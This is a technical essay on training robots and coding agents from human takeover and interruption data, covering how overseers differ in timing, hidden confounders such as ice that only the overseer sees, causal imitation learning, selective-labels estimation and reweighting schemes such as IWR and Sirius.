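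The participants' comments suggest this was because novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. One novice's timing may also have drifted, since they felt they had been too slow in one scenario and said they had stepped in during another as soon as they saw continued difficulty.

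The study's published analysis implies that expertise accounts for only about 7% of the variation in when participants stepped in, the scenario for about 30%, and differences between people of similar expertise, or chance, for about 62%. Each participant saw each recording only once, so the study can't show whether someone would step in at the same moment on a second viewing.

The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The test treats the 108 takeovers as independent, although 27 people made four each. If some people tend to take over early, four takeovers from one of them provide less evidence than one from each of four people. Only five participants were experienced, so a couple of unusually patient ones could shift that group's average.

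Stepping in at consistent times didn't make the novices' help more useful. When the researchers continued the simulation from each waypoint, the robot explored more after help from intermediate and experienced participants than from novices. Novices' waypoints brought no significant improvement over leaving the robot alone. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its important mistake in that scenario came late in the run, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, and few participants noticed and corrected it.

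A training set of novices' takeovers would therefore look orderly but include many that the robot didn't need. It would also contain fewer of the robot's actual failures, because novices often stepped in before they happened. But the single waypoint makes it harder to apply these results to ordinary supervision. People who can step in only once may save their chance, and these participants couldn't learn from their help because they never saw what it achieved.

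### Experienced users of a coding agent

Data from a coding agent seem at first to show the opposite effect of experience. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for its user. During the period studied, it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by the number of sessions they had completed:

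| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced overseers of the tunnel robot stepped in later, while experienced users of Claude Code interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes the higher rate to a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

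If this explanation is right, experienced people in both studies let the machine do more before they step in. But a learner that counted only interruptions would rate experienced users as stricter. To avoid this error, it would also have to count rejected requests and distinguish actions that a user approved from actions that ran automatically.

Other explanations are possible. If users were equally likely to interrupt in every minute of work, doubling the length of a turn would raise the rate per turn from 5% to almost 10%, even if nobody's threshold changed. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which people interrupt more. Or people who disliked letting the agent work alone may have stopped using it, which would leave a more trusting group among those with hundreds of sessions even if no individual had changed.

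A change in the agent can have the opposite effect. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A log from those months would mix the effects of a better agent with those of more experienced users.

Users also sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. RLIF would penalise the agent in all of these cases.

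Fatigue could cause drift too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention as they keep clicking to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, and takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. The figure alone is weak evidence, because most requests are probably safe. If 2% of actions are bad, an attentive user who rejects 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones also approves 97% of requests. It would be much better evidence of fatigue if users rejected a smaller share of planted bad requests over time.

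Changing the default setting can produce a similar shift. If the new default is for the agent to ask for approval only when the user requests it, the number of actions without a recorded objection rises immediately, even if neither the agent nor anyone's judgement has changed.

### Strictness, bad judgement and inconsistency in simulation

In simulation, researchers can vary one property of an overseer at a time. Spencer and colleagues varied strictness in the driving simulation they used to test EIL. The overseer scored every action with a fixed cost function and took over when the cost exceeded a threshold of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. After 200 steps, an intermediate threshold worked best, with low driving error and few expert actions needed. At the strict extreme, the overseer would drive all the time and the method would become behavioural cloning.

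Each of these simulated overseers was perfectly consistent, and no run combined two of them. The sweep is therefore evidence about how strict one overseer should be, but not about what happens when strict and lenient overseers supervise the same agent.

EIL's penalties suggest one problem with such a mixture. Suppose ten overseers watch the agent take the same action in the same state. Nine leave it alone and one takes over, so the learner gets nine labels of "good enough" and one of "bad". With $q$ as the action's score and $B$ as the threshold, the total penalty is

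$$9\max(0,\ q - B) + \max(0,\ B - q).$$

This is smallest at $q = B$. If nine overseers had objected and one had not, the best score would still be $B$. If the learner can set each score freely, every disputed action ends up at the threshold, however many people objected to it. A real model shares parameters between states, which blurs the effect. RLIF keeps more information about how many people objected, because its average penalty would be 0.1 for one objection in ten and 0.9 for nine.

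Spencer and colleagues used a car-racing test to study inconsistency in the overseer. The overseer was a network that received the track as an 8-by-8-pixel image and selected one of three steering angles. It scored similar-looking scenes so differently that EIL labelled some bad states good and some good states bad. Both EIL and HG-DAgger improved quickly at first and then stopped improving. According to Spencer and colleagues, the conflicting labels left no single best solution, and the result depended heavily on the learner's starting settings.

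A lack of capacity probably didn't cause the limit, because the learner used the overseer network's internal features and had the same form of output layer. But the same network decided when to take over and how to drive, so inconsistent timing and poor driving could both have contributed. Poor driving is a plausible part of the explanation because HG-DAgger, which copies the overseer's actions and learns nothing from steps where the overseer didn't intervene, also stopped improving. Testing the same driver with more consistent takeover timing would separate the two causes.

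In RLIF's test on the simulated walker, Luo and colleagues varied the quality of the overseer's judgement by giving it reference values learned from the data of a policy that scored about 10, 60 or 110, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert. An overseer with medium skill at controlling the walker trained agents that scored 38.8 with the worst values, 71.2 with the intermediate ones and 99.7 with the best. The pattern was much the same for the more and less skilled overseers. Worse values also made the results less predictable. For the medium-skill overseer, the standard deviation between runs was about 20 with the worst values and 6 with the best.

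An overseer with degraded reference values has the same mistaken preferences in every episode, so collecting more of their takeovers teaches the agent those preferences more firmly. Random slips don't repeat consistently in this way, which suggests that a consistent overseer with poor judgement can do more harm than a slightly erratic one with good judgement.

### Giving overseers the same instructions

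The simplest response is to ask all overseers to step in at the same point. In their experiments with the small real car, Spencer and colleagues told their human overseer to take over as consistently as possible, to prevent collisions and jerky steering. They trained the overseer to take over at about the same level of danger anywhere on the course, judging by the time to a collision or the car's instability. EIL worked well with this data, but the experiment had no uninstructed overseer for comparison.

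Instructions can't guarantee when overseers step in, because people may miss the point they aim for and may judge the same situation differently. If a novice and an expert both agree to step in when the robot is unlikely to recover, the novice will probably still step in first, because the novice expects less of the robot. Showing every overseer the same recordings before they start, and again every few weeks, would reveal these differences and any drift in each person's timing. Because the recordings stay the same, a change in timing could only come from the person, although people may start to remember the recordings.

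### A threshold for each person

Engineers can instead let overseers differ and include the differences in the model. In the value-gap model, overseer $i$ would have their own cost of stepping in, $c_i$:

$$g_i(s) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta(s) - c_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

On the path, the gap in value $\Delta$ is 0.8 at the edge and the noise $\sigma$ is 0.22. These values imply a cost of 0.52 for the strict overseer, who takes over on 90% of edge visits, and 0.80 for the lenient one, who takes over on 50%. The model predicts that in the centre the strict overseer will take over about once in 100 steps and the lenient one only about once in 6,500. Engineers could check this prediction against the log.

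This version assumes that overseers differ only in their reluctance to step in. The comments in the tunnel study suggest instead that novices and experts disagree about how likely the robot is to recover. That disagreement would change $\Delta$ more in some states than in others. A personal cost can account for it only if the disagreement is about the same in every state.

Estimating a separate threshold for each overseer also takes more data. After 20 visits to the edge, an overseer's estimated takeover rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to confidently distinguish that overseer from one whose rate is 70%. A common compromise is to estimate each person's threshold but pull it towards the group average when that person has supplied little data. Both methods require the log to record who was watching.

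Little direct evidence from real overseers supports this approach. Spencer and colleagues leave learning from several experts to future work, and suggest adapting the method of Loftin and colleagues, who estimated how often each trainer stayed silent after correct and wrong actions. That method learned faster with real people, but those people were rewarding and punishing a virtual dog rather than taking over from a robot.

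Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used the data from the 27 participants to build separate models of novices and experts. They assigned each intermediate participant to one of the two groups by performance. Their models predict where a person will place a waypoint, and each simulated person keeps a typical waypoint distance throughout a run. The models don't include a personal threshold for stepping in.

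### One model for everyone

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead fitted a single gate to all eight participants and all three tasks, because they wanted a model of general behaviour that would carry over to new tasks. Their data offer some support for a shared rule, since for every participant the robot had made less progress before takeovers than at other times. But the participants may have been unusually alike, because all had experience controlling robots remotely.

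People who follow the same general rule can have different thresholds for taking over. Teegavarapu and colleagues report no comparison between the pooled model and gates fitted to each participant, so it isn't clear how much accuracy is lost by pooling. Different thresholds could be one reason more than four in five of the takeovers the pooled model predicts don't happen.

A pooled gate may be good enough for comparing learning methods, because the aim there is to imitate a typical overseer. Six methods ranked in the same order with the pooled gate as with four real participants, though that is a small test. Using the gate to decide whether a particular person approved of a particular step is riskier. If a strict overseer takes over on 90% of visits to a state and a lenient one on 50%, a pooled rate of 70% understates how strongly not taking over signals the strict overseer's approval and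 overstates it for the lenient one.

### Trusting some overseers more than others

A learner could also give more weight to takeovers from reliable people. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier methods that estimate how much to trust each source of feedback, weight advice by its results, or learn when to reject it. For takeovers, the difficulty is measuring reliability.

Overseers' confidence ratings would have been a poor guide to how useful their input was in the tunnel study. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediate participants 4.2. Yet the intermediate participants' waypoints helped the robot more than the novices' did.

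Success after a takeover is also a poor measure by itself. Someone who steps in early starts from an easier position, and may get credit for successes the robot would have achieved alone. It is fairer to compare each takeover with what the robot would have done from the same position. Jiang and colleagues did this in simulation for 40 states, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more after help than without it.

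Jiang and colleagues use estimates of this kind to decide when the robot should ask for help. Their software predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and with help, and the robot asks mostly when predicted progress is low alone and high with help. They tested this with 20 people, mainly novices, who supervised a four-legged robot in ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. With this software, the robot explored 678 m² on average, compared with 596 m² when a fixed rule triggered the requests and 569 m² when it never asked. It asked for help 10.7 times per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rule. They didn't test whether the resulting interventions make better training data.

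Requests from the robot make the timing more uniform, but people still differ in what they do next. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, novices and experts responded to every request immediately, so only their waypoints differed. Under the fixed rule, the robot explored 199 m² with simulated experts and 190 m² with simulated novices. With the learned requests, the figures rose to 232 m² and 217 m², but the gap between the groups didn't shrink.

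## When the overseer sees what the agent cannot

Overseers step in at different times, and they often see different things from the robot. A person standing beside the raised path might notice ice that the robot's cameras miss. If the ice makes the person take over and also makes the robot fall, it is a confounder in the logged data.

Suppose the edge is icy on half of the robot's visits. Alone, the robot always falls on ice and reaches the goal on 40% of dry visits, so its success rate at the edge is still 20%. The overseer takes over on every icy visit and on 80% of the dry ones, which is still 90% overall. For 100 visits, that gives:

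| Ground | Visits | Takeovers | Untouched visits | Successes on untouched visits | Robot's true success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 50 | 50 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Dry | 50 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Both | 100 | 90 | 10 | 4 | 20% |

Nobody records the ice, so the learner has only the totals. The robot succeeded on 40% of its untouched visits, twice its true success rate. The figure is too high because the untouched visits were all dry, whereas in the version without ice the ten untouched visits were a fair sample of all visits to the edge.

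Weighting by position can't recover the 20%. It would give extra weight to untouched steps in places where they are rare, but these ten visits all happened in the same place, so they get the same weight and their average stays at 40%. More data doesn't help either. After 10,000 visits, the log would contain about 1,000 untouched visits with 400 successes, which is still 40%.

A critic that evaluates the agent's own action, as HIL-SERL's does, would also converge to 0.4 instead of 0.2. The success rate under supervision rises from 92% to 94%, because the overseer now leaves the robot alone only where it has some chance of success. A better-informed overseer therefore makes the robot look better on both measures.

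### What the log can't separate

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, makes the difference from the earlier example clearer. Without ice, the graph has arrows from the position to both the takeover and the outcome, and from the takeover to the outcome. The position is a common cause, so it links takeovers to outcomes apart from anything the overseer does. Comparing only visits to the same position removes that link.

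Ice affects both the takeover and the outcome. Comparing visits to the same position doesn't remove this second link between them, and nobody can remove it using a log that has no column for ice. A learner can correct for selection on a recorded variable, because that selection changes the proportions of cases in the data, but selection on a hidden variable looks the same in the log and can't be corrected from the log alone.

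Both arrows are necessary. If a slamming door startles the overseer into taking over but doesn't affect the robot's footing, those takeovers are effectively random, and the visits without a takeover remain a fair sample. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied judges' decisions about defendants and concluded that judges also seem to treat noise as signal. So an overseer who reacts to something the robot can't sense doesn't always have useful information that the robot lacks.

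### Copying someone who knows more

Hidden information also affects a robot that copies actions. Suppose the overseer takes short steps on ice and normal steps on dry ground. The log has 50 icy takeovers and 40 dry ones, all at the edge, so a cloned policy takes short steps there 56% of the time, whether or not the ground is icy. It will choose the right step on about half of its visits.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which a learner copies a motorway driver from drone footage. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also responds to. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The driver should accelerate only when the tail light and the traffic have the same value, and always gets this right. The tail light is equally likely to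 be 0 or 1 whatever the traffic is doing, so in the footage the driver appears to accelerate at random half the time. A policy that reproduces those probabilities perfectly scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

Zhang and colleagues also prove when copying can work. In their test, the arrows that lead out of the expert's action are first erased from the causal graph. If some set of variables that the learner can observe blocks every remaining connection between the action and the reward, the learner can match the expert's performance by copying how often the expert chose each action given those variables. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee a match for every system with that graph, although a particular data set may still allow one. When the expert and the learner use the same inputs, ordinary cloning is enough.

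The tail light in the motorway example still connects the driver's action to the reward, and the ice on the path connects the overseer's short steps to the robot's falls.

The robot doesn't need the overseer's own senses, though. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an example in which a driver responds to car horns and the learner has no microphone. The horns depend entirely on the traffic in front, behind and to the side, so a learner with cameras facing all three ways can work out when a horn sounded and match the driver exactly. Without the side camera, no policy does better than 0.5. Similarly, a thermometer could make up for a robot's inability to see ice if the temperature determined where the ice was.

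Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to tasks with several decisions, where checking each decision separately can give the wrong answer. In one example, an expert makes two choices. A hidden coin toss determines the first, and the second follows a visible signal that depends on the same toss. The toss cancels out, so the expert always scores 1. An imitator who can't see the coin has to guess the first choice, so the toss no longer cancels out and the imitator scores 0.5. This happens even though the example passes a standard test for estimating the effects of a series of actions.

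The new criterion starts with the last decision instead. Once that decision passes, the analyst replaces the expert's rule with the imitator's and moves back one step. The criterion allows an early decision to fail if later ones, based on visible information, make it irrelevant. This fits robots that can recover from a bad start. It also suggests a difficulty with takeovers, since an overseer's first move may be good only because the overseer, who can see the ice, also makes the next few.

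Sometimes the expert ignores the hidden variable in part of the data. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, consider a driver who follows a speed limit that is missing from the recordings. In heavy traffic, the driver's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so a learner can safely copy the driver's speed there. The overseer's actions in the centre of the path may be usable for the same reason. Deciding in general whether such exceptions make imitation possible is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for every case. The original criterion needs only a quick check of the graph.

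### When the amount of ice changes

Even a correct estimate of 20% holds only while half the visits are icy. If 10% were icy, the robot alone would succeed on 0.9 × 40% = 36% of visits.

A change like this can do more damage to a robot that copies the human. Suppose engineers fit a new robot with an ice sensor and train it on old recordings in which a human always walked the robot along the edge. The recordings don't include ice readings, but 70% of the steps are short. This could mean that 70% of the ground was icy and the human took short steps on ice, or that 30% was icy and the human took short steps on dry ground. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and engineers can rule one out only if they know how much ice there was. A robot that adopts the wrong one will do the opposite of the human on every step.

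Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this situation, in which the agent can see the hidden variable when it acts but the expert's data omit it. They assume the variable's distribution may differ by an unknown amount between the data and the agent's environment. If the variable affects the reward but not the transitions between states, policies that fit the data equally well can include both the best possible policy and the worst. But if the reward doesn't depend on the variable, any policy that reproduces the expert's pattern of states and actions is optimal, as long as the data cover every condition the agent will meet.

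Ice may be nearer the favourable end if the log includes small slips, because these help identify the icy episodes. Rewards also help. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an agent with access to the true reward can still use the expert's data and reach an optimal policy, whatever the change in the hidden variable. Their method resamples the recordings to match the agent's own experience as closely as possible. The robot on the path is worse off than their agent because it can't see the ice even when it acts.

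### Asking an expert who can see the ice

A live expert can prevent another error, in which the agent treats its own guesses as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it can only guess, but once it has picked a box, it predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a guess carries no information about where the prize is.

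Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They also tried a longer version with five slot machines, where an imperfect expert usually plays the best one. A model that treated its own choices as evidence mostly repeated a wrong choice in two of three sample runs. A model that learned only from the results of its choices was mainly playing the best machine by the end of all three. On the path, the overseer takes short steps only on ice, so a robot that happened to take a short step might conclude that it was on ice and keep taking short steps.

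The remedy is to let the agent act and then have the expert, who knows the hidden fact, say what they would have done at that point. The agent trains on the expert's answer, so it learns not to treat its own action as a clue to the hidden fact. DAgger collects labels in the same way, though for a different reason. Ortega and colleagues explain that recordings, however many, can't generally replace the live expert. Once the agent departs from a recorded action, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a different hidden situation.

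Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, prove that an agent can eventually do as well as a better-informed expert if it learns from histories produced by its own actions. The hidden variable must stay fixed throughout each episode, the history must reveal it, and the agent must be able to recover from its early mistakes. If $\epsilon$ is the agent's remaining error late in an episode and $H$ is the most reward the expert can lose while recovering from a mistake, the long-run gap in average reward between the agent and the expert is at most $\epsilon H$. For a policy cloned from recordings, the corresponding bound adds up all the errors from the start of the episode, and on some tasks the effects of early mistakes do persist.

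They tested this on a simulated runner whose target speed only the expert knew. The learner received a signal showing whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse, because it tended to repeat its previous action. DAgger's performance didn't drop sharply with the same history, and late in an episode it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without.

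If the robot on the path can discover the ice only by falling, its history won't help it. But if the whole path is icy on some mornings, a slight slip in the centre could warn it before it reaches the edge.

Live answers also don't correct the original estimate. An overseer's answer shows the robot what to do at the edge, but not how often the robot would have fallen there if nobody had stepped in. Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from the confounding that arises in observational data.

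### When the overseer chooses when to answer

These arguments assume an expert who answers every query from the algorithm. With a human gate, the overseer answers only by taking over, and may take over because of the ice. The consequences below are inferences from the path example, not results from either paper.

First, the proportions of the labels change. An expert who labelled every visit to the edge would give 50 labels for ice and 50 for dry ground. An overseer who takes over on every icy visit and a fifth of the dry ones gives 50 and 10. A robot that can't tell ice from dry ground would learn to take short steps 83% of the time instead of 50%. This may do no harm if the overseer is cautious, but the robot is no longer learning the expert's behaviour averaged over the states it visits.

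The lack of a takeover can also become a misleading clue. During training, the robot reaches the edge without a takeover only when the ground is dry. If the policy's inputs include the takeover flag, it could learn that there is no ice when nobody takes over. When the robot works alone, nobody takes over, so it would treat icy ground as dry.

Finally, the overseer's first action in a takeover responds to what the robot has just done, but for most of the takeover, the recent history consists of the overseer's own actions, which reveal the ice. A policy trained on these steps can learn to repeat the previous action. When it works alone, the previous action is its own guess, which doesn't reveal the ice.

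So only part of the advantage of a live expert remains. Engineers could keep more of it by using the takeover flag during training to distinguish the overseer's past actions from the robot's. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which should treat the user's text as evidence but not text they generated themselves. The robot could also ask questions at random moments. Ten questions asked on random visits to the edge would cover about five icy visits and five dry ones. People label actions poorly when they aren't driving, but "Is there ice?" is much easier to answer than "What steering angle would you use?"

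### Recording the ice or inferring it

The most direct remedy is to record what the overseer saw, either with another sensor or by asking the overseer. The record also has to cover steps where the overseer didn't take over, because marking each takeover "ice" doesn't show how often there was ice without a takeover.

If the log records ice, the learner can average the icy and dry visits separately. In the original example, it would find a 40% success rate on dry ground and no untouched visits on ice. That doesn't give the 20%, but it shows which data are missing. Suppose instead that the overseer had let one icy visit pass and taken over on 41 dry ones. The expected success rate on untouched visits would be 36%, and weighting the two kinds of ground equally would bring it back to 20%. But the estimate for ice, which gets half the weight, would depend on a single visit.

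When outcomes are missing because every overseer takes over, engineers might count them as failures. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming that their agreement suggests they are right. If every overseer takes over on ice and the learner counts those visits as failures, it gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 40% = 20%, which is correct. Without a record of the ice, counting all 90 takeovers as failures would give 4%. The assumption also fails on the bridge with railings if all the overseers are nervous, because the robot would have crossed safely every time.

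If nobody can record the ice, a policy with memory may be able to infer it. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) studies experts who can see a hidden variable that the imitator can't, and assumes that the variable stays constant throughout each episode. That assumption may be reasonable for the weather or the weight of a tool, but it poorly describes scattered patches of ice, where a slip at one spot does little to predict the next.

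### Using the past to remove noise

Some disturbances are hidden from the overseer too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone left and also shifts its next recorded heading left, so a cloned policy may learn to turn further left whenever the drone is already on the left.

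They remove this effect with an instrument, a variable that changes the learner's input but has no connection with the disturbance. An earlier position of the drone can serve this purpose. As an invented example, let the drone's current position be $s = z + u$, where $z$ comes from its earlier position and $u$ from a gust. The pilot tries to correct half of any deviation, but the gust also changes the recorded action:

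$$a = -0.5s + u.$$

If $z$ and $u$ are independent and vary equally, an ordinary regression of $a$ on $s$ gives a slope of 0. The clone would learn not to correct at all. The instrument uses only the part of the variation that comes from $z$:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(z,a)}{\text{Cov}(z,s)} = \frac{-0.5}{1} = -0.5,$$

which is the pilot's actual rule. This works if the earlier position is unrelated to the gust, affects the current position, and influences the pilot's action only through the current position. The noise must also simply add to the action. Otherwise the data give only a range for the answer.

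Swamy and colleagues list shared control as another case because software that assists the user changes the executed action, so the recording doesn't show what the user intended. The same problem would arise in systems that blend the human's correction with the robot's action.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines instruments with memory. Its example is airline pricing, where the people who set fares know about seasonal events that the data omit, while fluctuating costs affect the fares without anyone knowing at the time. The policy uses history to infer what the experts knew, and the method uses older history as an instrument to remove the noise. It did better than earlier methods in simulated control tasks. But engineers have to know roughly how long each disturbance lasts. If it lasts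 longer, they have to use older history, which is less informative about the current state and makes a weaker instrument.

Takeover data can violate these conditions. Overseers often wait several seconds to see whether the robot recovers, so earlier states directly affect their behaviour. Selecting only takeovers can also correlate variables that were previously unrelated. If an overseer steps in when past drift and the current gust together push the robot too far, then a takeover after little drift implies a strong gust. This would happen even if the overseer reacted instantly. Neither paper tests its method on takeovers.

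### Comparing strict and lenient overseers

Court data has the same gap. Researchers can find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge grants bail, just as they can see how an agent's visit to the edge would turn out only if the overseer doesn't intervene. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) examines how to evaluate predictions when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the one it is meant to improve.

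*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method called contraction, which uses the differences between decision-makers. Applied to takeovers, it would start with the visits in which the most lenient overseer did not intervene. Suppose that overseer left 60 of 100 visits alone and a stricter one left 50. To test a software gate, engineers would remove the 10 of the 60 visits that the software rates riskiest, then compare failures among the remaining 50 with failures among the stricter overseer's 50. This requires the two overseers to have supervised similar visits. The method also can't evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient overseer, so it can't show how the robot would do with no overseer.

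Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the choice of decision-maker as an instrument. If engineers assign overseers at random, the ice is equally common for both. The lenient overseer's additional untouched visits then provide an estimate for the robot alone:

$$\frac{\text{extra successes on untouched visits}}{\text{extra untouched visits}}.$$

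The result depends on where the second overseer is more lenient. Here are two possible overseers who each take over on 40% of visits, beside the original strict one:

| Overseer | Icy takeovers (of 50) | Dry takeovers (of 50) | Untouched visits | Successes on them | Estimate with the strict overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 40 | 10 | 4 | – |
| Lenient on both kinds of ground | 25 | 15 | 60 | 14 | 10/50 = 20% |
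| Lenient mainly on dry ground | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 16/50 = 32% |

The first lenient overseer lets 25 more visits pass on each kind of ground, so these visits are a fair sample and the estimate is correct. The second lets 10 more icy visits and 40 more dry ones pass. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is exact only if the difference between decision-makers is uncorrelated with the chance of success across the hidden conditions. They consider this assumption too strong for many uses, and no one can tell from the log which of the two overseers supplied the data.

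The economics paper *multi margin selection in leniency designs* makes a related objection to studies of judges. One judge may give most weight to the charge and another to the defendant's record, so two judges can be lenient at the same overall rate but toward different defendants. Judges may then not fall on a single scale from strict to lenient.

When an exact answer isn't available, Chen and colleagues calculate bounds. The basic idea is to count all the missing outcomes first as failures and then as successes. The strict overseer's log has 4 successes and 90 unknown outcomes, so the robot's true success rate could be anything from 4% to 94%. The first lenient overseer's log narrows this to between 14% and 54%.

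An upper bound on the success rate can be enough for a decision. In the earlier choice between a shortcut along the edge and the centre route, the centre route was worth 0.74. At a success rate of at most 54%, the shortcut is worth no more than 0.46, so the robot should take the centre route even though its exact success rate at the edge is unknown. With the strict overseer's log alone, the shortcut could be worth as much as 0.81, so it would be unclear which route is better.

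These comparisons need a reasonable amount of data from each person. *Leniency Designs* (2025) reports that the standard instrumental estimator works well with a few decision-makers, but with many, each person's measured leniency becomes noisy and can bias the result, so it recommends an estimator designed to avoid this bias. With only two or three overseers, the main concern is probably whether they supervised comparable episodes. Engineers would have to assign overseers to episodes at random within each version of the agent, since otherwise a lenient overseer who joined later would also have watched a better version.

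*Leniency Designs* also requires the assignment to affect outcomes only through the decision being studied. A judge makes one bail decision, but an overseer can leave the robot alone at one step and rescue it at the next, so the outcome of an untouched step depends on who was watching. Engineers can avoid this by treating the whole episode as one case and counting it as untouched only if nobody took over. They would have fewer cases, but each would show what the robot did by itself.

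## Reweighting mixed human and agent data

Engineers with one overseer and one log can still change how much each step counts, either to train a better policy or to estimate how the agent would perform alone. The best-known weights are meant for training and would give badly wrong estimates of that performance.

### Giving takeovers half the weight

HG-DAgger discards the agent's own steps. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can change the retrained policy so much that it starts to fail in new places. The paper's method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), also trains the policy to imitate the agent's steps, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.

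IWR is behavioural cloning with two classes of sample, the overseer's steps and the agent's. Half of every training batch comes from each class. Compared with an agent step, a takeover step therefore has a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{N_{\text{agent}}}{N_{\text{takeover}}}.$$

If takeovers make up 10% of the logged steps, each takeover step gets nine times the weight of an agent step. Mandlekar and colleagues justify the extra weight by pointing to bottlenecks, places where only a precise series of actions works, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. Overseers tend to take over just before a bottleneck and return control after it, so their steps show where the bottleneck is and how to get through it.

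They tested IWR on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds of training. The extra demonstrations in the second row contain about as many human steps as the takeovers:

| Training method | Threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Extra full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
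| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weights | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These success rates are all somewhat inflated because they come from the best saved version of each policy. Each method also collected its own data, so it is hard to tell how much the weights contributed. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore retrained the threading policies on each other's logs. IWR beat equal weights by 7 points on HG-DAgger's log and by 10 on the log collected with equal weights, but by only 1 on its own. Part of IWR's advantage may come from better policies collecting more useful data in later rounds.

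### Four classes in Sirius

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divide the log more finely. Their system, Sirius, gives every step in class $c$ the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the log and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. They set the target for takeovers to 50%, as in IWR. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the 15 agent steps before each takeover get none. The agent's other steps make up the rest. For an invented log, the weights would be:

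| Class | Share of log | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Agent's last 15 steps before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Agent's other steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The 15 steps last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. EIL also singles out the last 15 steps but teaches the agent to avoid those actions, whereas Sirius just doesn't copy them. IWR copies them like any other agent step.

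Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than with earlier methods. The real-robot figures come from one trained policy per method and 32 trials each, with a single operator. On two simulated tasks, performance peaked when takeovers had half the total weight, and it fell when any of the special class weights was removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one makes the data too uniform.

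They also found that they could discard the episodes with the fewest takeovers and keep only 500, about 15% of the data on one task, without losing performance. Discarding them makes sense for training, but the remaining log is even less representative of the agent's usual behaviour.

In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the 50% rule to a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm and hand. When an episode contains takeovers, they keep only the part from the last takeover to the end, discarding any earlier corrections. After three rounds, success was 20 and 30 percentage points higher on two tasks than with the same amount of data collected offline.

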